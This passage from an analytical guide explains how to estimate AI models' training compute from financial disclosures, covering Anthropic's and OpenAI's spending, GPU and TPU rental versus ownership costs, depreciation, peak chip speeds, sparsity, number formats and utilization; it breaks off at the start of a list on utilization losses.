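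The relevant line is "compute and infrastructure" expense. Anthropic put it at $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It was $9.863 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. That was 58 percent of the quarter's revenue, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026).

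This line combines spending on development and on serving customers. Sacra cautions that it includes more than the cost of answering customers' requests, so you can't use it to work out Anthropic's profit on those requests or treat it as spending on training. "Infrastructure" could also cover costs other than chip time, so the filing's definition needs checking.

Companies also report research and development (R&D) spending, but this includes costs other than compute, such as staff. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. That is more than its entire compute and infrastructure spending for the same six months, so at least $0.8 billion of it must have paid for something else. The real amount was probably much larger, because part of the compute and infrastructure spending went to serving customers. Development compute is the spending that falls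 in both categories, and you can't work out its size from either total.

An estimate therefore needs an assumption about how Anthropic divides its compute. If half of the $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026 went to development, and final runs took 10 to 23 percent of that half, then the final runs for all the models produced in that period cost between $0.9 billion and $2.2 billion. The one-half share is a placeholder. Assuming a quarter instead would lower the estimate by 50 percent, and assuming three-quarters would raise it by 50 percent.

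Two sources could help replace the placeholder. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. An allocation in chip-hours would be close to what this step requires, while one in FLOP would first need adjusting for utilization. Epoch AI has also used reports in The Information to divide Anthropic's spending into R&D compute, other compute and remaining costs. That breakdown draws on a December 2025 projection of $4.5 billion in revenue and $5.2 billion in EBITDA losses for 2025. EBITDA excludes depreciation and amortization, so such a figure would omit any research compute that a company amortizes.

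#### Rapid growth and mixed prices

Anthropic's compute spending is growing so fast that the choice of quarter can change an estimate considerably. Sacra gives second-quarter revenue as 2.08 times compute and infrastructure expense, which puts that expense at about $5.6 billion. The expense then rose by nearly 80 percent in three months. A single quarter is also too short to cover most of the work behind a model, so it is better to use four quarters, as Denain and Wu do.

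Annualized figures can mislead for the same reason. Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), puts third-quarter spending at close to $40 billion annualized, which is about four times what Anthropic spent in the quarter. Its actual expense for the first nine months of the year was less than half that annualized figure, so an analyst who used $40 billion as a budget for models released in 2026 would greatly overstate their compute.

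The third-quarter total also combines compute bought at very different prices. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Sacra puts spending on the short-term compute at $5 billion, about half of the quarter's expense. If that compute cost $3 per chip-hour and the rest cost $1.50, the average would be about $2, but a training budget would buy twice as many hours at the lower price as at the higher one. The average price is reliable for training only if training and serving customers used the same mix of the two.

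Finally, a filing contains much larger figures for money the company has committed but not yet spent. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. Sacra reports that only $69.8 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and that some payments run to 2045. The chips covered by the later payments can't have trained any model that exists today.

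### SpaceX's filing and OpenAI's leaked accounts

A supplier's filing can show part of what a customer spends on compute. SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for compute, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. At that rate, a full quarter would cost $3.75 billion, equivalent to 38 percent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the third quarter. This helps check Anthropic's total but doesn't show how much goes to training, because Anthropic could also use the chips to serve customers. SpaceX counts the same money as revenue, so it doesn't show what SpaceX spends on training its own models.

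Morningstar also reports that SpaceX built the first two clusters at its Colossus II site for $2.7 million per megawatt of power, according to an earlier draft. SpaceX later deleted the figure. To convert this construction cost into the cost of a training run, you would need the cluster's size, its useful life and the length of the run.

OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter article based on reporting by the journalist Ed Zitron. OpenAI paid close to half of the $34 billion to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. That sum, about $17 billion, should not be read as a training budget, because some of it paid for serving customers. OpenAI has also had to share revenue with Microsoft, and those payments buy no compute. The figure also leaves out compute from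 other suppliers, so it could be too high or too low even as an estimate of OpenAI's total compute spending.

The 2024 figures are older and less official than these audited accounts, but they are more useful for estimating training compute because they separate training, research and inference.

### Brockman's $50 billion

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave an even broader total when he testified in May 2026. Quartz reports that he said the company spent roughly $30 million on computing in 2017 and would spend a projected $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives a similar figure for 2026, which it describes as money OpenAI has committed to spend.

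Brockman was in a position to know, and the two numbers are good evidence that OpenAI's spending has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year on average. But neither can be assigned to a single model. The $50 billion covers all of OpenAI's computing for a year that had not finished when he testified. At $2 per chip-hour and 35 percent utilization on H100s, $50 billion converts to 3.1e28 FLOP, over 130 times the estimate for GPT-4.5.

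The $30 million for 2017 is just as hard to divide among models. Converting any part of it to compute would also mean using 2017 chips and prices, since the H100 came out five years later.

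## Choosing the price of a chip-hour: rental or ownership

Once you have isolated the cost of the final training run, you need the price per chip-hour that the spender paid, which can be far from the price on a cloud company's website. For Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, plausible prices between 2022 and 2024 run from about $0.70 for a company that owned its chips to $3.40 for a customer who rented by the hour. For the same spending, the low price gives a compute estimate nearly five times as large as the high price does.

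### List prices, commitments and private deals

Cloud companies rent out chips on several terms. On-demand customers pay a published hourly price and can stop whenever they like. Customers who commit to a year or more pay less per hour, and some companies publish those prices too. Large customers negotiate their own terms, which usually stay secret.

On-demand prices are the easiest to find, but they are the least reliable guide to what a training run cost. Most rentals by volume are privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). AI developers dominate the longest contracts, which run for four or five years and cover clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts, or more. (A hundred megawatts is enough for about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.) On-demand prices also respond slowly to the market. A provider typically holds its price constant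 for a long time while the share of chips in use rises and falls, then changes it in one jump, often after contract prices have moved.

When Cottier and colleagues estimated training costs from a database of 90 historical rental prices, they defaulted to the published price for a three-year commitment. They had asked several cloud companies for quotes and found that real prices were negotiable and sometimes far below the published ones. Training runs last a few months and developers may commit for less than three years, but they concluded that the three-year price was the closest, on average, to the discounted price a developer would be privately quoted, even for a shorter commitment.

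A few quotes are weak evidence for a rule that affects every estimate. But OpenAI's price for A100s, the best-documented private price for those chips, fits the rule fairly well.

### The price Microsoft charged OpenAI

In 2024 The Information published an analysis of OpenAI's finances based on internal data. Other outlets repeated its figure of about $1.30 an hour as a discounted price for Microsoft's A100s, but they disagreed about the unit. Data Center Dynamics (2024) gave it as the price of an A100 server, while The Decoder gave it as the price of a single chip. These servers hold eight chips, so the compute estimate changes by a factor of eight depending on which price is used.

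The price was per chip. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* (2024), another summary of the same analysis, gives a price of around $10.30 per hour for an eight-GPU server, or $1.29 per chip. OpenAI's total bill helps to confirm this. Data Center Dynamics reported that OpenAI was on course to spend nearly $4 billion a year on inference, using the equivalent of 350,000 A100 "servers". These must have been chips, because running 350,000 chips for a year at $1.30 an hour costs $3.99 billion, while 350,000 servers at $10.30 an hour would cost over $31 billion.

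Microsoft's public prices for the same server were $13.64 an hour on a three-year plan and $27.20 an hour on a pay-as-you-go basis. OpenAI therefore paid 24 percent less than the three-year price and 62 percent less than the pay-as-you-go price. If you converted an OpenAI cost to compute at either public price, your estimate would be too low by the same percentage.

Prices agreed between partners can be even further from list prices. According to emails quoted by PC Gamer, OpenAI paid Microsoft $0.24 per GPU-hour in 2016, when the list price was $1.15. One of the emails, a later request to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, describes a project that would need "something like $300M at Azure list prices" (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service). At the 2016 list price, $300 million buys 261 million GPU-hours, which would have cost $63 million at OpenAI's 2016 price. To convert the $300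 million, you would use the list price because the email gives the figure at list prices.

AI developers sometimes pay very little cash for their compute. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, the deal included a lot of Azure credits, and Azure then earned barely any revenue from OpenAI, according to internal data seen by The Information. OpenAI's cash spending on Azure in those years would be a poor guide to how much compute it used.

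### A100 and H100 prices since 2022

The best guide to prices in 2022 contracts is a survey of startups and larger companies in *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, January 2023). It found that clusters of 256 A100s typically rented for about $1.50 per chip-hour, though some customers paid less. Azure's three-year list price was $1.36, but Patel noted that few customers wanted to commit for three years to a chip released in 2020.

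| Date | Terms | Price per A100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Typical price for a 256-chip cluster | $1.50 |
| January 2023 | Azure list price, three years | $1.36 |
| 2024 | Azure list price, three years | $1.71 |
| 2024 | Azure list price, pay as you go | $3.40 |
| 2024 | OpenAI's price from Microsoft | $1.29 |

The two three-year prices may be for different versions of the A100 or different kinds of plan, so they are weak evidence that the price rose. For a large customer that rented A100s in this period, $1.30 to $1.50 is a reasonable range.

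H100 prices are much better documented. SemiAnalysis publishes a price history going back to early 2023 alongside its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The firm surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers every month. The ranges below run from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

| Date | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | no figure | $2.70–3.40 |
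| First quarter of 2024 | no figure | $2.50–3.10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint of the one-year range fell from about $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose by almost 40 percent to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and from image and video generation. Memory chips had also become so expensive that some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. By April, an H100, a chip released in 2022, cost about as much to rent as it had in mid-2024.

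Prices for the rest of 2026 are from other measures and fluctuated widely. 정 (2026), in iNews24's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that the rate on Ornn, a trading platform for computing, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for transactions at smaller cloud companies and a median of $3.53 for advertised prices. By the end of November, rates were falling again because of a sudden chip surplus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

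These figures and the one-year series describe different kinds of rental, so they can't simply be joined. Even two series from the same firm can move differently. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index that mixes contract prices with prices from cloud companies and online marketplaces. It fell slightly from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, while the price of one-year contracts rose by almost 40 percent.

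#### The date of the contract

The relevant price is the one from when the developer arranged its computing, not from when the executive made the remark or when you make the estimate. Cottier and colleagues approximate the contract date by taking a model's publication date and subtracting the length of the training run plus two months for preparation. If they don't know how long the run took, they assume 33 days, the median for the models in their data.

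Suppose a model came out in March 2026 after three months of training on rented H100s. Counting back five months from release gives October 2025, when the price was $1.70 per chip-hour. Using the March price of $2.35 instead would lower the compute estimate by 28 percent.

For the largest developers, even this may not go back far enough. A company that signed a five-year contract in 2023 may still have been paying the 2023 price when it trained a model in 2026. Renewal doesn't always update the price either. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts in 2026 at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. Without information about the contract, it is worth trying prices from several years to see how much the compute estimate changes.

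### What an hour costs an owner

A company that owns its chips pays no rent, but the chips lose value as they age. Its amortized ownership cost is the value that a chip loses in an hour, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues build this up from the price of a single chip. For an A100 in the spring of 2022, the steps are:

1. Take the price of the chip, about $15,000 when the A100 came out in 2020.
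2. Add the rest of the server. Nvidia's own eight-chip A100 server cost 1.66 times as much as eight separate A100s, which brings the cost per chip to $24,900.
3. Add the equipment that connects the servers. This makes up about 19 percent of the cost of a whole cluster, so divide by 0.81, which is the same as multiplying by about 1.23. The installed cost is about $30,700 per chip.
4. Reduce this for age. The method assumes that value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip keeps about 72 percent of its value each year. After 21 months it keeps 57 percent, or about $17,500.
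5. Find the loss per hour. At that point the chip is losing value at a rate of 32.2 percent a year, or about $5,640. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives $0.64.

In one line:

> hourly loss of value = installed cost × 10^(−0.14 × age in years) × 0.322 ÷ 8,760

The 0.322 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10, which converts a rate in orders of magnitude per year into a continuous annual rate. The chip loses only 28 percent of its value over a year because the rate applies to the remaining value, which keeps shrinking. The chip's age is counted from 90 days after it went on sale, to allow for delivery.

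The rate of 0.14 is based on how quickly AI chips' performance per dollar has improved. In this model, an old chip loses value because a new one does more for the same money, and wear is not counted. Cottier and colleagues thought they could ignore breakdowns because Nvidia replaces faulty chips under warranty. They also checked the cluster of 384 A100s that trained BLOOM, which had one or two failures a week. Even if every failure had destroyed a chip, the chips would have lasted 3.7 years on average.

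Electricity adds little. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, a factor taken from an H100 server. Cottier and colleagues assume that GPUs use 75 percent of their maximum power on average and that cooling and power distribution add another 10 percent at the largest companies. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour:

> 0.4 kW × 1.82 × 0.75 × 1.1 × $0.08 ≈ $0.05 per hour

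The total is about $0.69 per chip-hour, but some of the inputs could easily be different. A100s were selling for $12,500 by 2022, and Epoch AI takes 15 percent off the cost of large clusters because big buyers negotiate discounts. Either change would lower the hourly cost. The method leaves out the building, maintenance staff and interest on loans, which would raise it. It also assumes that the chip is busy every hour of the year. If the chips worked only 80 percent of the time, and the owner charged the idle hours to its training runs, the loss of value would be $0.80 per hour of use instead of $0.64.

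The hourly loss varies less than the depreciation rate does. Cottier and colleagues give a range of 0.10 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, and in this example the hourly loss is $0.54 at the low end and $0.70 at the high end. A chip that depreciates faster loses a larger share of its value during the run, but it has less value left when the run starts.

### Rental costs about twice as much, on average

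Given the twofold average gap that Cottier and colleagues found between renting and owning, an ownership price roughly doubles the FLOP that you infer from the same dollars. The A100 is a typical case. Azure's three-year list price of $1.36 in early 2023 was almost exactly twice $0.69. With the A100's peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and 35 percent utilization, $10 million converts as follows:

| Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | FLOP |
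|---|---|---|
| $1.36 (rental) | 7.4 million | 2.9e24 |
| $0.69 (ownership) | 14.5 million | 5.7e24 |

Part of the difference is the cloud company's profit. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) treats cloud prices, especially on-demand ones, as an upper limit on the actual cost of training. Using these prices to convert a reported cost into compute therefore gives a lower limit on FLOP.

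The factor of two is an average over models published up to 2023, and the ratio changes with rental prices. If an H100 cost its owner $25,000, for example, Cottier and colleagues' formula, with their average server factor of 1.64, gives an ownership cost of about $0.83 an hour in October 2025 and $0.74 in March 2026, including electricity. The price of a one-year rental contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour over the same period. Renting was therefore about twice as expensive as owning in October and more than three times as expensive by March. The formula assumes that a chip steadily loses value as better ones appear, but customers were paying rising prices for old chips in those months.

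### How long a chip keeps its value

Company accounts generally use a simpler method than Cottier and colleagues. They assume that equipment will last a certain number of years and charge the same share of its price in each one. This is straight-line depreciation, and the result depends heavily on the number of years. For an A100 with an installed cost of $30,700:

| Assumed life | Cost per hour, with electricity | Chip-hours for $10 million |
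|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.22 | 8.2 million |
| 4 years | $0.93 | 10.8 million |
| 5 years | $0.75 | 13.3 million |
| 6 years | $0.63 | 15.8 million |

Epoch AI's 2023 study spread the purchase cost over only two years, which would make an A100 cost $1.80 an hour. Cottier and colleagues' method gives an hourly cost, before electricity, of $1.13 when the A100 is new and $0.64 after 21 months. These figures are close to what a three-year schedule would give at first and what a five- to six-year schedule would give later.

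Whether to use three years or six is now publicly disputed because the choice affects the reported profits of some very large companies. A company that spreads the cost of its chips over more years charges less against each year's revenue. In 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who bets on falling share prices, accused big technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that AI chips last too long, according to 정. SemiAnalysis recalls that financial analysts criticized any cloud company that used a six-year schedule. Most people in the industry expected H100 rents to drop considerably once Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, arrived in large numbers.

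In early 2026, some customers renewed H100 contracts through 2028. A chip that started work in early 2023 would then still be rented out in its sixth year. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from September 2026, argues that demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keeps older chips useful for longer than is usually assumed. That would be a reason to expect such long rentals to continue.

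Ornn and SemiAnalysis both have a stake in the rental market, since Ornn runs a trading platform and SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals. Still, the contracts are better evidence than a forecast, and they count against a three-year life for the H100. They are weaker evidence that chips in general last six years, because a shortage will keep almost any chip in use. By the end of November, The Information was reporting unsold capacity and falling rental prices.

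You often don't need to decide who is right about how long chips last. If a figure comes from a company's accounts, the right number of years is the one in those accounts, even if you think it is unrealistic. Suppose a company charges $10 million of depreciation and electricity to a training run, using a six-year schedule and A100s like those in the table. The run used 15.8 million chip-hours. Assuming a three-year life and dividing by $1.22 would give 8.2 million, which is wrong even if the chips do last only three years. The chips' actual life affects the estimate only when you don't know the company's schedule, and then it leaves you uncertain by a factor of about two.

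### Why the purchase price is so much larger

The A100 example shows why buying hardware can cost 10 to 100 times the value that one training run uses up. The installed cost is $30,700, but three months of use at $0.69 an hour comes to only about $1,500, a twentieth as much. Most of the remaining cost is for other work before and after the run. The chip had already lost 43 percent of its value when the run started, and it could train something else afterward.

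The ratio of 20 matches Cottier and colleagues' ratio for GPT-4. They match because GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so a three-month run would have started when A100s were about 21 months old by their method. For a one-month run on chips of that age, the ratio would be about 60.

You can still use a purchase price, but it only gives you the number of chips, so you need another source for how long they ran, such as the developer's own statement or the gap between its announcements. If a company spent $100 million on a cluster of A100s at $30,700 per chip, it bought about 3,300 chips. If it then trained a model on all of them for 90 days, the run took about 7 million chip-hours. Dividing the $100 million by $0.69 per chip-hour would give 145 million, about 20 times too many. The $30,700 doesn't include land, buildings or power plants, so you need to subtract any money spent on those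 before dividing.

### Google's TPUs

Google is the hardest case, because it trains its models on TPUs that it designs itself. Cottier and colleagues found no purchase prices for TPUs, as Google had never sold them, although it rented some of them out through its cloud service. They estimated the cost in two ways. For the TPU v4, announced in 2021:

- The low estimate starts from what it costs to manufacture the hardware in an H100 cluster, about $8,665 per GPU, and adjusts for the TPU's lower speed and earlier date. This gives $2,203 for the chip alone. It is probably too low, because it leaves out Google's research and its work with Broadcom, the company that helps to design the chips. Google also makes fewer chips than Nvidia, which raises the cost of each one.
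- The high estimate asks what the TPU would have sold for if Google had priced it like an Nvidia chip of similar performance. This gives $12,119, which is probably too high, because the price of an Nvidia chip includes a markup.

Cottier and colleagues used the geometric mean, $5,176. With the server and network added using the average factors, a new TPU v4 would cost Google about $0.39 an hour before electricity. The low estimate gives $0.16 and the high one $0.90, so $10 million could pay for between 11 million and 61 million chip-hours. They say their amortized costs are accurate only to within a factor of five for models trained on TPUs, compared with a factor of three or four for GPUs.

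More data on manufacturing would narrow the range, but it wouldn't show which costs Google would include. Epoch AI points out that Google may pay less per hour for its own chips but first had to pay to develop several generations of them. A cost figure from Google might include some of that development cost or none of it. Cottier and colleagues' $30 million figure for Gemini Ultra doesn't help either, because they calculated it with this method, so converting it back to compute would be circular. For a Google model, almost any other evidence about compute is likely to be better than cost.

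None of this applies to a company that rents TPUs from Google. It pays a rental price like any other cloud customer, so you can convert its spending to chip-hours at that price.

### Which price to use

Find out whose books the figure comes from, then whether that party rented or owned the chips.

| Source of the figure | Price to divide by |
|---|---|
| A developer that rents | The rental price in its contract, or the three-year list price from around the time it signed |
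| A developer that owns its chips | Amortized ownership cost, on the company's own schedule if you know it |
| An announcement of what a cluster cost | Installed cost per chip, which gives the number of chips |
| An outside estimate that states an hourly price | The same hourly price |

Two companies can record different costs for the same training run. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft owned the data centers OpenAI used in 2024, so OpenAI's spending converts at a rental price of something like $1.30 per A100-hour. If Microsoft reported its own cost for the same run, the figure would probably be lower, and you would divide it by an ownership price. Done correctly, both calculations would give the same number of chip-hours. Mixing them, for example by dividing OpenAI's rent by Microsoft's ownership cost per chip-hour, would give the wrong number.

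SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a large cloud company rents a cluster from a smaller one, then rents it to an AI developer and keeps some of the revenue. An hour on one of those chips has three prices: the owner's cost, what the large cloud company pays and what the developer pays.

When it's unclear whether a developer rented or owned its chips, the estimate should be a range calculated from both prices. Averaging the two would hide the uncertainty. For many developers, whether they rented or owned is public even when the price isn't, because companies that build data centers full of chips tend to announce it.

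### When a law sets the price

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have priced training at average cloud rates, regardless of what the developer paid. A company that owned its chips could therefore have crossed the bill's $100 million threshold after spending much less. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP at 35 percent utilization takes about 80 million H100-hours, which would cost an owner about $59 million at the $0.74 an hour calculated earlier. At October 2026 market prices, the same hours would count as $220 million if "average market price" meant actual transactions, or $283 million if it meant advertised rates. Both are well above $100 million, so the ambiguity wouldn't have mattered for that run, but it could for a run on chips that do more work per dollar.

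If a company states a cost to show that it is above or below a legal cost threshold, the right price for converting that cost into chip-hours is the one the law specifies. The company's actual cost per chip-hour could be half that price, and using it instead would double the compute estimate.

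## Choosing the chip, the number format and the utilization

To turn chip-hours into operations, you need to know how fast the chips worked. In 16-bit formats, Nvidia's GB200 has 20 times the peak speed of the V100, and a training run may reach from a fifth to a half of its chips' peak speed. Developers who don't disclose their training compute often don't disclose the chip, number format or utilization either, so you usually have to infer them.

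### Dating the hardware

You can estimate the training period by counting back from the release date, as you did for the contract date. The candidate chips are those the developer could have had in large numbers by then.

A chip's launch date is a poor guide to when developers trained large models on it, because large clusters come later. The H100 came out in 2022, but *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) dates its mass deployment to the first half of 2023. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200, a Blackwell-generation chip that comes in racks of 72, because the software was immature and the connections inside the racks were unreliable. Leading developers were still training on H100s, H200s (H100s with more memory) and Google's TPUs. A model released in July 2025 after a three-month run would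 have trained from about February to May, so it is very unlikely to have used GB200s.

The chips that cloud companies design have similar dates. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made its Trainium3 chip generally available on December 2, 2025 (AWS, *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training*, 2025). In November 2025, Google said its Ironwood TPU would reach customers within weeks (insideHPC, *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs*, 2025). These dates apply to outside customers. Google can use its own chips earlier. Its next training chip, TPU 8t, was still "coming soon" in August 2026 (Google Cloud, *Tensor Processing Units*), so an outside customer can't have used it for a model released before then.

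Knowing the developer also helps identify the chip. When a paper doesn't name the hardware, Epoch AI may assume, for example, that Google used that year's TPU generation. A Chinese company may have used H800s, as DeepSeek and Moonshot did. Chips stay in service for years, so an H100 remains a reasonable guess for many models released in 2026. If two chips are plausible, an estimator can do the conversion for both, each at its own price.

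### Peak speeds and what a dollar buys

The table gives peak speeds without sparsity in BF16, a 16-bit format, and FP8, an 8-bit one. The speeds come from the makers' documents, including Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* and AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*, except the V100's, which comes from Epoch AI and is in FP16, another 16-bit format. The last column shows how many BF16 operations a dollar would buy at peak speed, so you still have to multiply it by the utilization.

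| Chip | BF16 peak (trillion FLOP/s) | FP8 peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Price per chip-hour | Date and terms | Peak BF16 FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 (FP16) | none | no figure | | |
| A100 | 312 | none | $1.50 | January 2023, 256-chip cluster | 7.5e17 |
| H100, H800 | 989 | 1,979 | $2.80 | Early 2024, one-year H100 contract | 1.3e18 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | $12.36 | July 2026, AWS reservation | 6.6e17 |
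| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | $14.04 | July 2026, AWS reservation | 5.8e17 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | $10.58 | July 2026, AWS reservation | 8.5e17 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | no figure | | |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 459 | $1.89 | 2024, three-year list price | 8.7e17 |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | 918 | 918 | $1.22 | Three-year list price | 2.7e18 |
| TPU7x (Ironwood) | 2,307 | 4,614 | $5.40 | 2026, three-year list price | 1.5e18 |
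| Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | $2.24 | Mid-2026, AWS reservation | 1.1e18 |
| Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | no figure | | |

The AWS prices come from *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, AWS's price list for reserving chips for a fixed period. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) dates the Blackwell prices to July 1. The TPU v5p price is from Google Cloud. The v6e price is from Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, and the Ironwood price is from Redress Compliance, a consultancy. Spheron says that Google has never listed a price for Ironwood, so the $5.40 Ironwood price is less certain than the others.

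The rows aren't strictly comparable because the terms differ. AWS charged $5.19 for an H100-hour in July 2026, about twice the price of a one-year contract that spring. If Blackwell reservations carry a similar markup, a B200 on a one-year contract would cost about $6 an hour. A dollar would then buy 1.3e18 FLOP at peak, the same as it bought on an H100 in early 2024.

Guessing the wrong chip generation causes a smaller error if the speed and the price come from the same row. If you assume H100s at their 2024 price but the run used A100s at their 2023 price, the estimate is 1.7 times too high (at equal utilization). Combining the H100's speed with the A100's price of $1.50 makes it 3.2 times too high.

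When chips are rented from the same seller on the same date, compute per dollar differs little between generations. At AWS's mid-2026 prices, a dollar bought between 5.1e17 and 8.5e17 peak BF16 FLOP on every Nvidia chip in the list, from the A100 to the B300, because prices were roughly proportional to peak performance. If you know the date and the terms but not the chip, choosing the wrong one should therefore change your estimate by less than a factor of two.

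A private discount can matter more than the choice of chip. Spheron cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic pays about $1.60 per chip-hour for Ironwood. At that price, a dollar buys 5.2e18 peak FLOP, more than three times what it buys at the list price.

Newer chips have a clearer advantage for developers that own them. Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100. Its peak throughput is 2.5 times as high, so an owner gets about 1.6 times as many peak FLOP per dollar.

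### Quoted speeds that assume sparsity

Nvidia's chips since the A100 can skip part of the work if a model's zeros follow a regular pattern (sparsity), which doubles the speed Nvidia can quote. Nvidia's A100 data sheet lists both BF16 speeds, 312 and 624 trillion FLOP/s. Its H100 page lists only the higher speeds, 1,979 in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8, and marks them with an asterisk. The 1,979 figure is easy to misread because it is also the H100's FP8 speed without sparsity. Using it as the ordinary BF16 peak doubles the compute estimate.

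Blackwell chips require another step because Nvidia quotes speeds for whole systems. Nvidia's GB200 page gives 360,000 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 for a rack of 72 chips. Dividing by 72 and then by two for sparsity gives 2,500 trillion FLOP/s per chip, and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) derives its peak in the same way. The B200 and B300 come in servers of eight, for which Nvidia gives 36,000 trillion. The same calculation gives 2,250 trillion per chip, 10 percent less than for the GB200.

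Halving the quoted speed doesn't work for every chip or format. In BF16, Trainium2 reaches 2,563 trillion FLOP/s with sparsity and 667 trillion without it, a ratio of almost four, according to AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture*. It is safer to use a speed the maker labels "dense", which means without sparsity.

### Number format

On Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips, the FP8 peak is twice the BF16 peak, but the ratio differs on other chips. FP8 gives no extra speed on TPU v5p or v6e, while Trainium3 is 3.75 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16. AWS announced Trainium3 with the FP8 figure, and using that figure for a BF16 run would overstate the compute almost fourfold. Nvidia's preliminary figures put the ratio above four for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Makers have also begun to advertise 4-bit speeds, and Tom's Hardware lists the TPU 8t's peak in that format.

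The format affects the estimate because Epoch AI counts an FP8 operation the same as a BF16 one. A developer that switches to FP8 therefore gets more FLOP for the same money, but not twice as many. Patel and Nishball report benchmarks of Llama 3.1 405B on up to 2,304 H100s, with utilization of about 54 percent in BF16 and 43 percent in FP8:

> BF16: 0.54 × 989 trillion ≈ 534 trillion FLOP/s
>
> FP8: 0.43 × 1,979 trillion ≈ 851 trillion FLOP/s

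The peak speed doubled, but the achieved speed rose by a factor of only 1.6, and by just under 1.5 for a model the size of GPT-3.

The utilization and the peak speed must therefore refer to the same format. Multiplying the BF16 utilization by the FP8 peak would give 1,069 trillion FLOP/s, 26 percent above the true speed. Multiplying the FP8 utilization by the BF16 peak would give 425 trillion, half the true speed.

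Papers define utilization differently. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it against the peak of the format in use. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* instead divides the speed of 4-bit training by the BF16 peak, which makes it easy to compare methods but allows utilization above 100 percent. If a paper states the achieved FLOP/s per chip, the estimate can use that number directly, without the peak or the utilization.

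When the format is unknown, BF16 is a reasonable default for a recent large model. Denain and Wu use it for the H800 unless the developer says that it trained in FP8. If a developer used FP8 without saying so, the estimate would be too low by a factor of about 1.5. For MiniMax-M2, the one FP8 model in their sample, they use a peak of 1,513 trillion FLOP/s, which matches the slower PCIe version of the H100 rather than the version in the table, whose FP8 peak is 1,979. This error happens to have little effect, because they apply the same utilization range to both formats and 1,513 is 1.53 times the BF16 peak, close to the speedup that the benchmarks found.

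Epoch AI suggests assuming 32-bit numbers for models trained before 2019, and 16-bit numbers for large models that companies trained later. It says the compute estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model trained on a single V100, an older chip, could change by a factor of four depending on the number format and whether the run used the chip's specialized matrix circuits.

### What lowers utilization

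Chips lose time in several ways during a run:

- **Memory.** Processing speed has grown faster than memory speed, so waiting for data has tended to become a bigger problem.
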